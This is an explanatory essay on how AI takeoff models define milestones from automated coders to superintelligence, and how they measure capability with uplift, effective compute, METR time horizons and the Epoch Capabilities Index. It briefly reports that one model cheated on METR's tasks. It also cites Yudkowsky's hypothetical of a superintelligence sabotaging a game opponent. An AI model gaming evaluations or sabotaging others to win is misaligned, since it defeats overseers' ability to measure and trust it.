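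Because the SAR must pass both tests, its arrival date depends on the slower skill. The group expected this to be taste, since there is plenty of code to learn from and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running. By August 2026 there was some evidence that taste might not lag far behind. One of the group's forecasters cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which the model Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans. However, the tasks all had verifiable answers, which many of the hardest choices in research lack.

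### Uplift

Several of these comparisons depend on uplift, the speedup from using AI. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland called uplift in AI software research the "progress multiplier." If one week of research with AI improves the software as much as N weeks without it, the multiplier is N.

"Without AI" means without the help of AI systems newer than 2024. Researchers in the comparison may run experiments on newer models and use those models to produce training data, but may not let the models propose, choose or carry out experiments.

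The comparison also excludes progress from adding compute, apart from increases of around 1%. Otherwise a company that had simply bought more chips would seem to have better AI. Because the comparison leaves out compute, uplift exaggerates the effect on overall AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of current progress comes from training compute. If software uplift is 5 and compute grows as before, overall progress is about three times as fast, the average of 5 and 1.

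Coding uplift is not the same as research uplift. Suppose researchers spend 50 of every 100 hours coding, and AI makes the coding 100 times faster. The coding now takes half an hour, everything else still takes 50 hours, and the total falls to 50.5:

uplift = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 100) = 1.98

If coding takes up half of research time, making it a hundred times faster makes research about twice as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. For a hundredfold coding speedup to make research five times as fast, coding would have to take up about 81% of the time.

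Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder (SC) to make coding about 100 times faster and research five times faster. They chose the research figure because they think a company with coding that fast would change which experiments it runs and how it runs them. The simple calculation assumes that the company would keep running the same experiments.

It also matters whether a figure for coding uplift refers to more coders or faster ones. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, speed increases with roughly the square root of labour, so a hundred times as many coders would finish the work only about ten times as fast.

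### Why the comparison needs imaginary staff

Suppose a company's 1,000 researchers make ten times as much progress with AI as they would without it. The company then fires 900 of them because the AI does their jobs. Progress with AI hardly changes, but without AI the remaining 100 might manage only a third of what the 1,000 did. The uplift rises from 10 to 30 even though the AI is the same.

To prevent this, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare every company with the same imaginary staff: the researchers the leading company would have if its hiring had followed past trends and nobody had automated anything. This also stops a small company from scoring higher than a large one that uses the same AI. They also hold compute fixed, because AI makes better use of extra compute than people do. Their definitions of the SC and the SAR use the same imaginary staff as the baseline for the 30-fold copies,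 so a company can't reach either milestone by firing people.

Kokotajlo and Lifland call this the "least bad solution" they have found. But as a company relies more on AI, its real staff resemble the imaginary staff less, and it becomes harder to say how fast research would have gone without AI. The AC's definition avoids part of this problem by hypothetically placing the AI in a present-day company, whose staff really exist.

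### 99% automation of AI research

Kwa's simpler model for METR has a single milestone, AI that can do 99% of the tasks in AI research. It doesn't separate research taste from coding, because Kwa sees early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves. The milestone also doesn't specify a budget or a number of AI copies. Kwa assumes that once AI can automate a task, it does the task so quickly that the other tasks never have to wait for it.

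The milestone translates easily into uplift. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, which multiplies the human labour on each remaining task by between 1.33 and 2. If AI could do 99% of the tasks, that labour would increase a hundredfold, but with an exponent of 0.2 on labour, research output would be only about 2.5 times as high.

Kwa reads the model's dates as forecasts of the AC or the SAR, but in the model's equations an AI that can do 99% of tasks meets neither definition. Only people can do the last 1%, and nothing can substitute for those tasks, so research stops completely when human labour is set to zero. A company forced to choose between its people and the AI would keep its people. In Cotra's terms, such an AI has not reached even adequacy. This follows from an assumption that Kwa made deliberately conservative, and a real company would probably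 find some way to cope with the last 1%. Even so, the share of tasks AI can do is different from its ability to manage without people.

### Hard cases

Cotra warns that if a milestone may be only a few years away, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time until it is reached. The cases below meet some of the definitions but not others.

| What the AI does | SC | AC | SAR (December 2025) | 99% of AI research |
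|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the coding, but it needs 40% of the company's compute | No | No | No | Only if it also does nearly all other research |
| 95% of the coding, and nothing works until people fix the rest | No | No | No | No |
| 95% of the coding well, and the rest badly enough that people usually redo it | Probably not | Yes, if it alone would match the human coders on 5% of compute | Only if its taste also matches the best | No |
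| All the coding, while a person chooses the experiments once a week | Yes, if fast and cheap enough | Yes, on 5% of compute | Only if its own choices would match those of top researchers | Depends on how much work the weekly choice replaces |

The expensive AI shows why the definition needs a budget. The short version of the AC definition has none, so a company with enough money might well prefer this AI to its coders. Under the 5% limit the AI is not an AC, but it would become one if its running cost fell to an eighth, even with no new abilities. Cotra's milestones have no explicit budget, but running costs still matter because chips used to write code are unavailable for experiments, which slows research.

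In the second case, "95% of the code" may mean 95% of the lines, which could be the easy ones and save little time. If it instead means 95% of the work, then by Amdahl's law coding can become up to 20 times as fast, which is also the uplift that the AI Futures Project associates with the AC. An AI that is useless on its own could therefore produce that uplift. A reader made a similar objection in a comment on the group's August update, that no speedup of human coders, however large, proves that the AI can work without them. The objection applies to the group's simple method, which extrapolates uplift until it reaches 20. It applies less to the full model, where the milestone comes when AI can do every coding task and the simulation calculates the uplift at that point.

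An SC does 30 weeks of its best human colleague's work in one week, so needing human judgement once a week is less of a limitation than it sounds. The person is like a manager who looks in about twice a year. If the judgement is about which experiments to run, it doesn't affect either coding milestone. If it is about the code itself, the AI can still be an AC as long as, without the person, it would make a slightly worse decision and carry on rather than get stuck. Cotra thought in 2026 that AI agents left to run all of AI research would probably get stuck within weeks, but would not have been shocked to learn that they could already keep going.

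An AI can meet the technical definition of the SAR even if a weekly conversation with the person would improve its choices, because the definition compares its taste with that of a human staff as skilled as the company's top researcher. The group's summary of the SAR, as AI that makes all human researchers obsolete, would exclude such an AI. If the weekly decision takes one hour of what used to be a 40-hour week, AI has automated 97.5% of the work, which is less than Kwa's 99%.

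## Superintelligence as a distance above the best humans

An AI company could in principle test whether an AI has replaced its coders or researchers, because it employs the people it would compare the AI with. A superintelligence would be more capable than all of those people, and a forecaster has to decide how much more capable.

The usual definitions of superintelligence don't specify how far above the best humans an AI must be. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), imagined machines able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Davidson's summary for the funder Open Philanthropy describes AI that "very significantly surpasses humans"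 at about 100% of cognitive tasks. Under these definitions, an AI that did research twice as well as the best person alive might qualify, or it might have to be a thousand times better. In a simulated trajectory, AI can reach those two levels weeks or decades apart.

Good's argument requires only a small lead over people, so he didn't need to specify its size. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, and a machine slightly better at it than people could design a better machine. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, grades machine performance at a type of problem as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. It defines "strongly superhuman" as better than all humans "by a significant margin", but doesn't specify the size of that margin either.

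### Repeating the distance from the median to the best

The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) as an AI that is twice as far above the best researcher at an AI company as that researcher is above the company's median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the same way for every cognitive task, but took the best and the median from a whole profession instead of one company.

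In April 2025 they measured the distance as a ratio. If the best researcher's work is worth R times the median researcher's, then

SIAR = best × R² = median × R³

Ratios are distances on a logarithmic scale, which they thought fitted the spread of researchers' abilities better than an ordinary scale. The choice of scale matters a lot. Suppose the best researcher is worth 3.25 median ones. On an ordinary scale, adding the difference of 2.25 two more times gives an AI worth 7.75 median researchers, or 2.4 times the best. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by 3.25 two more times gives an AI worth 34 median researchers, or about ten times the best.

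The 3.25 figure comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight researchers and covers research taste alone. The survey's figure for all skills together was 6.25, but they used the smaller one because they expected engineering to matter much less by then. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, they set the SIAR's progress multiplier at 250, ten times the SAR's 25. With 6.25, it would have been about 39 times the SAR's.

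The definition compares skill and ignores any delays from scarce compute, but survey respondents estimated how much faster research would go. If even the best researchers have to wait for chips, these estimates understate the difference in skill.

The definition also contains a slip. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the SIAR's lead over the top researcher is "2 doublings more" than that researcher's lead over the median, but they explain this as a difference twice as great on the log scale, which is a different quantity. Suppose the top researcher is worth 3.25 median ones. Doubling the difference on the log scale squares that ratio, so the SIAR would be worth about 10.6 top researchers. Adding two doublings multiplies the ratio by four, which gives 13. With a ratio of 6.25, the factors are 39 and 25. The two readings agree only if the ratio is exactly four, which is what Kokotajlo and Lifland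 had guessed before they saw the survey answers. Their forecast uses the squared ratio.

The threshold for ASI depends heavily on which group the median researcher is drawn from. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at a leading company probably has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. If the world's best researcher works at one of these companies, the ratio of best to median across the field is about 10 to 33. An ASI would then have to be roughly 100 to 1,000 times better than the best human at AI research, compared with about 10 times for a SIAR. Their estimate is near the bottom of this range. They thought that using the worldwide median added slightly less than one more step the size of the gap between SAR and SIAR, and that becoming equally good at everything else would take about another half step.

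### Standard deviations and parallel Earths

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project began measuring the distance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people are spread around the average. On a normal, bell-shaped curve, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average, one in 44 is more than two, and one in 740 is more than three.

Once an AI beats everyone on a company's real staff, its rank among them doesn't measure how far ahead it is. The group therefore imagines drawing an unlimited number of researchers from the process that produced the real ones, for example by sampling from parallel Earths. It then takes the share of these researchers that the AI would beat and converts it to standard deviations from the median on a normal curve. An AI that would beat 99.9% of them scores 3.1 standard deviations above the median.

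The AI becomes a SIAR when its lead over the best real researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median. Since the median is zero, the SIAR's score is three times the best researcher's. If the best researcher is one in 1,000, they score 3.1 standard deviations and the SIAR scores 9.3, which about one person in 10^20 would reach. Finding such a person would take more than ten billion Earths where everyone was an AI researcher. If the best researcher is one in a million, the SIAR scores about 14.3.

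To convert these scores into research ability, the model has to specify how much ability increases with each standard deviation. According to a reader's summary in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum copy of the group's announcement, the model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.53. The table uses that factor throughout and leaves out the model's upper limit on taste.

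| Rarity of the best researcher | Best researcher's score | SIAR's score | Rarity of a human at the SIAR's level | SIAR's taste relative to the best researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 1 in 7 × 10^11 | 7 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 1 in 10^20 | 14 times |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 | 14.3 | 1 in 5 × 10^45 | 56 times |

The best of 1,000 researchers is usually better than the best of 100, so a company can raise the threshold just by hiring. If it grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 of similar quality, the taste required of a SIAR rises from about 19 times the median researcher's to about 51 times.

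If every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, the April and December methods give the same answer, since 3.7 squared is about 14. The new method's advantage is that it needs only a ranking. A jury can rank novelists even if nobody can say how many times better one is than another.

The December version also drops the April requirement that the SIAR be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the company's researchers. Instead, the SIAR has the same compute budget as the SAR and must still qualify as an Automated Coder.

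### TED-AI and ASI

A SIAR may be poor at everything except AI research, so the group has two further milestones for cognitive work in general. One is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which equals or beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the technical definition, if the AI were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do all of them at once, because there may not be enough chips to run the copies, but it must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

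The technical definition looks easier to meet than the short one. Most people in remote jobs are not top experts, so an AI could replace them by matching ordinary staff. The hardest jobs, perhaps including AI research, could also fall within the 5% that the AI doesn't have to do.

This makes little difference in the simulation, because the model doesn't simulate jobs. One parameter sets how many median-to-best jumps above the SAR an AI must be to count as TED-AI, so the model uses research ability to estimate when AI reaches that level of general ability. The AI Futures Project calls this translation "very rough".

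An ASI must automate the same 95% of jobs under the same conditions, and perform them at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. Here, "median professional" means the person who would have median skill at the job if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had professional training in it.

Using an imaginary median prevents the threshold for ASI from being lower in a profession just because its ordinary members are so good. Suppose the best person in each of two professions is 5 standard deviations above the median trained SAT taker. One profession is so selective that its median member is at 3, while the other accepts anyone, so its median is at 0. If the real medians were used, an ASI would have to be 4 standard deviations above the best human in the selective profession but 10 above in the other. Using the median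 trained SAT taker for both makes the required distance 10 in each.

Nobody can observe this median, because there is no data on how well the typical SAT taker would do theoretical physics after years of training. Part of the group's stated aim is also to remove the effect of a profession's size, but its wording replaces only the median. A large profession is likely to have a more exceptional best member than a small one, so some of that effect remains.

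### Is skill a distance at all?

The parallel-Earths method starts with a ranking and assumes a normal curve to convert it into distances. IQ scores rest on a similar convention. The assumption is needed because a ranking alone doesn't show distances, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show how far apart the runners were. It matters here because the model makes each standard deviation worth a fixed gain in research.

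A little evidence supports this within the human range. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of the model's makers cites a survey with 12 responses, but recommends taking it with "a huge grain of salt". In the survey, the gain in taste per standard deviation was about the same between the 90th percentile and the top researcher as between the median and the top. The ratio of the two gains was 1.01 assuming 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100.

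Another commenter there objects to treating taste as a general competence. The commenter sees it as a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, and that lose value as the field moves on to problems where they no longer apply. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives a compatible account, based on research on human experts, in which skill depends on developing the right mental representations. If that is right, an AI would have to keep running experiments to stay ten times above the best researcher, and the model projects that compute for experiments will be scarce.

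The same unit then has to measure ability in every other job. A chess player and a translator can have the same score in standard deviations, but equal scores need not have equal consequences. At 9.3 standard deviations, an AI might produce 50 times the output in one skill and make slightly fewer mistakes in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland's half step from research to everything else assumes that many of the skills transfer. The ASI threshold therefore depends on how ability is measured and, separately, on whether it is general enough to transfer in this way.

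### Beyond the best possible human

At 9.3 standard deviations, a SIAR is three times as far from the median as the best researcher in the survey evidence. A commenter who had gone through the model with its makers had "no idea" whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times better. The reply was that limits in the model make taste grow more slowly than this rule implies, and that the rule approximates the model well around the human range. The reply didn't include evidence about what a mind nine standard deviations above the median could do.

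Imagining parallel Earths can't supply the evidence either. However many Earths there were, nobody on them would run as fast as a racing car, because human muscle and bone can't do it. The car would beat 100% of people, which is an infinite score on a normal curve. If human brains have a similar ceiling, the first AI to pass it would go from a finite score to an infinite one and immediately meet the SIAR's standard for taste, even if it were only slightly better than the best possible human.

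The simulation avoids this because it multiplies taste by a fixed factor per standard deviation, until the limits slow it down, instead of sampling people. Above the human range, "one standard deviation" therefore just means "1.53 times better".

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had used multiple Earths for a different purpose, to argue that researchers could be much better than today's best. They suggested that with a thousand Earths, or a million, somebody would have about ten times the research taste of the best researcher alive, which is roughly SIAR level. The normal curve from December gives much less. If today's best is one in a thousand, the best from a thousand times as many people would be one in a million and have about twice the taste. The best from a million times as many people would have about 3.4 times the taste. For the original guess to be right, exceptional researchers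 would have to be much more common than the curve allows.

They also appeal to a version of Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. By analogy, the unseen part of the range of talent may be about as large as the observed part, so the best achievable human could be as far above today's geniuses as they are above their ordinary colleagues. They call this "highly speculative". AI would have room to go further, because it could have a larger brain or learn in ways that no human brain does.

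Altogether, they expect that it is possible to get at least a thousand times better than the best humans at choosing experiments. They see no sharp levelling off at the top of the human range and no reason to think people are near the limits of intelligence. But they are unsure how far away those limits are, and compare themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea until he can no longer stand and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

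The April definition of a SIAR requires only a tenfold improvement over the best human, so a SIAR would still be possible if the thousandfold estimate of headroom were a hundred times too high. But if the true limit were five times the best human, no AI could become a SIAR, however much compute it had.

### Tasks with no room at the top

Research may have a low ceiling, but some tasks certainly do. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, almost any adult can learn to play perfectly, so the median and the best players are equally good and twice the distance between them is zero. A superintelligence would therefore meet the standard in this game by playing as well as everyone else.

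A harder game can make the standard impossible to meet. In a hypothetical board game that always ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, suppose the median professional avoids defeat in 60 of 100 games against a perfect opponent, and the best human in 98. The best human is then 1.63 times as good as the median professional, and under the April 2025 rule an ASI would have to avoid defeat in 261 of 100 games.

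Under the same rule, counting defeats instead of games saved makes superintelligence at this game achievable rather than impossible. The median player loses 40 games and the best loses 2, which is 20 times fewer. The ASI must lose 400 times less often than the best player, or one game in 20,000, which a perfect player easily manages.

Measuring skill in standard deviations doesn't remove the difficulty. If one trained person in a million would play the game perfectly, an AI can tie with those people but not beat them. Its score therefore can't be much more than 4.8 standard deviations above the mean for trained people, which in most cases is well short of three times the best human's score.

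Yudkowsky's definition makes an exception for such tasks. It requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman or at least optimal, so perfect play is enough where nothing better is possible. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent. The ceiling on a narrowly defined task may therefore disappear once the task includes everything the AI could do to succeed.

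The AI Futures Project's definition has no such exception, though "virtually all" tasks and 95% of jobs allow some slack. That is enough if only a few odd games have ceilings, but it may not be if ordinary work has them too. *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of the AI 2027 scenario, notes that computers are far better than people at chess but that there might be little room to improve on them at messier tasks, such as forecasting or persuasion. Many remote jobs involve forecasting or persuasion. If the best humans are already close to what the available information permits, an AI could equal or slightly outdo them at everything and never count as an ASI. Adding Yudkowsky's exception would fix the definition, but someone would still have to find out where each ceiling is.

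### Discoveries no human could make

Measuring superintelligence by the speed of research leads to the opposite problem. A progress multiplier of 100 means that AI achieves in a year what people without AI would achieve in a century. If people could never make a discovery without AI, no amount of time would be enough, so the multiplier is infinite. Something similar is already true of chess. Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never play as well as the top programs.

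They raise the problem and say they "aren't sure how to handle this conceptually". They suggest reading a multiplier of 1,000,000 as a mixture, in which AI is 1,000 times faster than people in some fields, much faster than that in others, and infinitely faster in the rest. An ordinary average doesn't work this way, because it is infinite if AI is infinitely faster in even one field in a thousand. A modeller can still enter a large finite number, but can't estimate it by asking how long people would take.

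This affects the very high multipliers after ASI more than the SIAR's multiplier of 250, which comes from comparing people with each other. Still, as AI gets closer to doing work that humans couldn't do at all, a ratio to human speed describes its work less well.

### A whole research field as the yardstick

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) instead defines ASI by comparison with large groups of people. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. Over ten years, 20,000 experts would do 200,000 person-years of work, about the effort of an entire specialised research field.

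The experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without this limit, the human standard would keep rising as people's tools improved, and in the extreme case the experts could build an ASI and have it solve the problem for them. The AI Futures Project deals with this rising standard by imagining its AI in the present day.

Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter test, under which an AI counts as an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. They rejected it partly because people working with AI might stay useful until far beyond the first ASI, which would put the threshold much higher. They also thought it could mislead people into thinking humans would be obsolete, even though someone would still have to direct the AI towards results that humans want.

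Comparing an AI with a research field avoids most of the difficulties with distance. The AI only has to do better than the group, so nobody has to measure how much better, extend a curve beyond the human range or invent a median professional. Games that experts already play perfectly remain a problem because no AI can outperform those experts, and Genewein and colleagues also have only the phrase "virtually all tasks" to allow for such games. Nobody can actually run the comparison either, though what whole fields have achieved in a decade gives some idea of the standard.

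Google DeepMind's threshold also measures something different, because a single ASI may consist of millions of copies working together. On problems that are easy to split up, a TED-AI could beat 20,000 experts by sheer numbers, even if no copy were better than the best human. More copies would never make it an ASI by the AI Futures Project's definition, which requires it to do each job far better than the best human does. By buying enough chips to run more copies, a company could therefore bring the same model much closer to superintelligence by Google DeepMind's definition without bringing it any closer by the AI Futures Project's.

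## The scales on which models measure capability

To forecast when AI will reach a milestone, a modeller has to place today's AI and the milestone on the same scale. The takeoff models use effective compute, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for each AI model from many benchmarks.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute, a count of operations, multiplied by software efficiency, which is measured relative to a baseline such as 2020 software. If training an AI to score 60% on some test took 10^24 FLOP with 2020 software and takes 10^23 FLOP with 2025 software, the 2025 software is ten times as efficient. A 2025 training run of 10^25 FLOP then has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms.

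Effective compute can be defined only relative to a separate measure of performance, and different tests can give different values. If the new methods mainly improve mathematics, they might match the old mathematics score with a hundredth of the compute but need half of it to match the old translation score. A training run that used 10^25 FLOP would then count as 10^27 FLOP on the mathematics test and 2 × 10^25 on the translation test.

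The AI Futures Project makes this point in its August 2026 update to explain why its website now shows ECI by default instead of effective compute. It adds that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The update doesn't elaborate, but one likely reason is that companies can also raise capability by giving a finished model more compute to think with. Both Davidson's model and GATE allow this tradeoff.

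### Measuring down and measuring up

Even with an agreed test, there are two ways to compare old software with new, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call measuring "down" and measuring "up". Measuring down means finding how much less compute the new software needs to match the old software's performance, while measuring up means finding how much more compute the old software would need to match the new software's.

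Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute above 10^20 FLOP adds 10 points to a test score with old software and 15 points with new. At 10^24 FLOP, the old software scores 40 and the new software 60. The new software could have scored 40 with about a twentieth of the compute, so it is about 20 times as efficient when measured down at the old software's score. The old software would have needed 10^26 FLOP to score 60, so the new software is 100 times as efficient when measured up at its own score. If the old software could instead never score more than 50, the gain measured up would be infinite.

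Kokotajlo and Lifland again use Magnus Carlsen as their example of such a ceiling, because no amount of study would make him as good as the best chess programs. They acknowledge that measuring upward is harder, since someone would have to run outdated methods on enormous amounts of compute or guess what would happen.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree with Davidson about how much difference this makes to r, the number of times the value of AI's research work doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI is doing the research and r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. Davidson estimated r mainly by measuring down. Kokotajlo and Lifland say he then multiplied the estimate by 2 to allow for new capabilities at the same compute. They think this correction is too small for the gains from abilities that older methods might never reach. Their median for r is 4, while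 they give Davidson's as 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in later work.

The correction can decide whether a model predicts an intelligence explosion. Efficiency data alone gives an r of 0.7, which means that progress slows down, but a correction that doubles r to 1.4 means that progress accelerates. The chess example is a good argument that the correction could be large, but it can't tell us how large without knowing how much of AI research involves abilities with such a ceiling. They worked backwards to their figure of 4 from guesses about how many years human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, rather than measuring upward from current capabilities.

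### The time horizon

METR's time horizon measures capability in human working time, a unit that people can understand without knowing anything about AI. The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) Each AI attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

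METR next fits a curve for each AI, relating its success rate to the logarithm of task length. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t,

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the AI's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table shows two invented AIs, both with a 50% horizon of four hours.

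| Task length | Success rate with β = 1 | Success rate with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

The 80% horizon is an hour for the AI with the steeper curve and 15 minutes for the other. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, and that 50% horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

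A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements. The human time is how long a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, would need, rather than someone who already knows the project. The AI's even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

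Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, though the linear relationship holds fairly well outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a tenfold increase within the range of 2 to 30 minutes is weak evidence of a large gain in ability.

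### Whose working time?

The unit depends on the people METR times, who have about five years' relevant experience on average. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Timing faster people would shorten the measured length of every task, and so every AI's horizon.

People also vary a lot in how long they take to do the same task. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time and uses an expert's estimate instead, and 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their recorded lengths, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high. Correcting for this might cut the leading AIs' 50% horizons by around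 30%, with a plausible range from no cut to 60%.

Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. METR excludes them because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task, but someone giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3.

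The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of these tests. An error that made every task look half as long as it is would halve every horizon but not change the growth rate. An error that grew with task length would change it. If METR's better professionals tended to do the harder tasks, for example, those tasks would look too short and METR would be underestimating growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more of METR's data.

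### When a better AI gets a shorter horizon

In its March analysis, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the same slope has to fit both easy and hard tasks. Removing occasional failures on trivial tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon moved in the more sensible direction, nearly doubling to over two hours. But an AI that improves only on the hardest tasks may get a shallower curve and therefore a shorter 80% horizon.

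In the March analysis, one slope shared by all AIs predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by also letting the difficulty curve bend. Neither change helps much with the shortage of long tasks, which METR regards as the main source of uncertainty.

### The price of a long task

Measuring how long people take on long tasks is expensive. If four professionals each attempt a one-hour task, METR pays for four hours of work, but if the task takes a working month, it pays for more than 600 hours, and some of the four may fail. METR also has to design a month of work that a program can grade. When METR (2026) introduced its current suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

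Month-long work also differs in kind from METR's tasks, because people usually do it with others and the tasks are self-contained. METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person, so according to the January note there is "no right answer" to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who still gets feedback from a manager or could do the whole job alone.

AI has improved faster than METR could add tasks. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives this model's horizon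 as at least 16 hours and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. In June, METR couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure. The updated suite includes much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

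Comparing a working week in November with 16 hours in May combines the effects of better AI and different tasks. January's change of task suite cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed.

### Why the horizon might become infinite

The time horizon also has a problem at the top of the scale. An AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If an AI succeeds more than half the time at every length, its horizon is infinite. The AI Futures Project expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of all lengths, and concludes that the trend must reach infinity at some point.

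A time horizon that grows exponentially, say by doubling every four months, eventually passes a million years but is always finite. For the horizon to become infinite by some date, the doublings have to get faster. In the accelerating version of their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling take 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

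The argument doesn't show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Growth could still accelerate later, but modellers have to guess a number for this, and according to the January note, that guess can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

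The argument also needs a different definition of the horizon from METR's, which is the task length at which an AI succeeds 50% of the time. People often fail at long projects. If only 20% of those who start a certain ten-year project finish it, an AI that finishes 30% of the time is better than they are but still has a finite horizon by METR's definition. The conclusion is sound if "horizon" instead means the length at which AI stops being better than people. The AI Futures Project concedes that the matter is confusing and depends on how horizon lengths are interpreted. Even so, the horizon of an AI good enough to replace all coders might fall anywhere in a huge range.

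### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being useful once every new model scores close to 100%, and a harder one then replaces it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts old and new benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index counts 41 benchmarks, few of which cover both the oldest and newest models.

The difficulty is that a high score can mean a capable model or an easy test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the solution, which comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and

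expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

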